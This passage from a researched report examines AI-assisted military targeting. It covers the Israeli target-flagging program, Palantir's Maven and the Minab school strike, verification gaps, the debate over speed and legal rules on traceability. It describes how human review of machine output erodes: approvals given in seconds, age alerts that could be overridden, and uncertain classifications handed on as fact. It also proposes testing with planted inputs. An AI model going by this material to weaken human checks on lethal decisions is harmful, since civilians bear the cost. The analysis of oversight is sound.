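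The number of people on the list depended on where the army set the threshold. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants, so the program may have learned to flag people who resembled civil servants. The officers said an internal check of several hundred cases found the program right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

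Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They could not tell from that check whether the man was a militant or a rescue worker with similar phone records.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers and the military disagree about what the program did and how much people checked its output, and no public inquiry has tested their accounts against each other.

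### The checks, one by one

The table compares the checks that an analyst needs with what the published accounts show for Maven and the databases that feed it.

| Check | What the published accounts show |
|---|---|
| Provenance and shared origin | Many sources in one display, but no description of how a user traces an item to its first observer |
| Weights | Nothing about how users could see or change them |
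| Completeness of the frame | Object classes and no-strike zones, but no sign of an "unknown" or "something else" for a site |
| Conflict | Since Minab, a function that flags inconsistencies |
| Quantity displayed | Boxes, heat maps and priorities without a published definition |
| Runner-up hypotheses | Alternative ways to strike a target, but no alternative accounts of what the target is |
| Inputs that decide the result | Nothing |
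| Age of the data | Alerts about old records in the target-development software |

The age check is the best documented of these checks, and commanders could bypass it. Officers soon treat an alert as routine when it appears on a large share of targets, particularly if the same officer has to approve hundreds of them. An alert would be harder to skip if it gave the date of the last image and blocked approval until someone looked at a new one. That would also slow the work, which is presumably why the software allowed an override.

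The row on runner-up hypotheses may matter most. A choice between two missiles doesn't help if the target building is a school. For a fixed site, the useful alternative hypotheses are that its use has changed, that it now has two uses, or that the coordinates are for the building next door.

The new function for finding inconsistencies could fill part of this gap, although its method and miss rate are not public. It can compare only the information it receives. In Minab it would have needed access to the 2019 note, a recent satellite image or the internet. Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings online turned up the school. Staff who know that Maven now checks for errors may also check less carefully themselves.

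Armed forces can test some of this without Palantir's formulas. In a training copy of the software, they could enter the same made-up report twice, give a school an outdated military label, or add a contradictory note, and see whether the list changes. A learned model can be tested this way as easily as Dezzy could, but Dezzy's users could also look up why the result had changed.

### The argument over speed

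Supporters of these systems point first to the amount of data they must process. In a statement quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools sift this data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans will always make the final decision on what to strike. Stanley credits Maven with helping the US military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Tom's Hardware reports that about 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

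They also expect fewer mistakes. When one system replaces several, staff in different places look at the same picture, and a report is less likely to sit unread in a separate database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, because software can compare far more images and documents than people can. The 2019 note partly supports this argument, since a well-connected system would have found that kind of report. However, Maven was in use and did not find it.

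Critics see the gain in speed as part of the danger. In *Algorithms of War* (2023), Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that a faster tempo creates risks for civilians. They noted that armed forces sometimes slow down on purpose to gather more information and consider other options, a practice known as tactical patience. In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey feared that speed and scale leave too little room for the precautions the law requires before an attack.

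The ICRC also warns that errors can build up when the output of one system becomes the input of another. A classifier may give a building a score of 0.7 for "military", and the next program may store only the label. Later users then treat the uncertain classification as fact. The entry for the Minab site similarly kept its label long after the reason for it had gone.

It can also be hard to determine who is responsible. At Minab, Palantir pointed to the government's duty to supply good data, while some officers expected Palantir's software to detect bad data. Rebecca Crootof, in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022), argues that this problem is older than AI. International criminal law punishes people who intend harm or act recklessly, but has no good way to hold anyone accountable for accidents of war. On this view, AI makes an existing gap more visible, and a rule about AI alone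 would not close it.

Both sides say that a person should decide, but they disagree about how much that person can still check. Maven can reportedly generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, and 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each. The US struck targets more slowly than that. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent an average of 42 minutes on each of the 13,000 targets, and about 14 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000. In this example, most of the time pressure comes from the order to strike so many targets at once and the number of staff, both of which commanders can change.

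The supporters have a strong case if staff used the saved time to verify doubtful sites, and the critics have one if staff used it to produce longer target lists. Bloomberg's sources described compressed deadlines and an overwhelming first day, which favours the critics in this instance, though nobody has published figures for the time spent on each target.

The other missing fact is how error rates compare with and without the software. A system that halves the share of mistaken targets but triples the number of targets still produces 50% more mistakes. Supporters tend to cite accuracy per target while critics cite total harm, so both can be right about the same system. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, shares part of the critics' concern and told Albergotti that there will be a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".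 The experiments on automation bias support his concern.

### The duty to verify, and rules on tracing

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The US has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty customary law, which binds every state. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

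In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the school's status, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

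Software can change what is "feasible" under this rule. A commander with a paper file and an hour to decide can claim that nothing more was possible. That claim is weaker if the screen showed an alert, or if a program could have compared old and new images in minutes. As these systems get faster at checking, the law may require their users to check more.

Other texts deal with AI directly, and several of them mention traceability.

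| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | US policy | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and staff who understand the technology |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | US policy on autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | US-led, not binding | Methods and data sources that defence staff can audit |
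| NATO AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | Commitment by the allies, not binding | Explainability and traceability, including through review of methods and sources |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Not binding | Respect for international law at every stage of a military AI system's life |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Not binding | Staff who can understand, explain and trace a system's outputs |

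REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The blueprint from its Seoul summit comes closest to the checks an analyst needs, because it concerns outputs and the people who receive them. The Pentagon's principle of traceability mostly concerns how engineers build a system. A developer could satisfy it with thorough documentation while an officer in a headquarters still could not find out why the system had listed a building.

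The Pentagon's directive leaves a larger gap because it covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, but not software that prepares a list for a person to approve. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 to stop autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation, would also exclude this software. It would not apply to strikes that a person authorised, such as the one on Minab.

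Governments have not moved steadily towards stricter rules. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon put speed first and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment of the AI. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, that February endorsed the final declaration. The US and China did not endorse it. A follow-up UN resolution in December 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva but set no standard for tracing an AI system's output.

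The US House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill would both require the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the investigation is complete. Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly finished for months, but in October the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, which would mean the 30 days had not begun.
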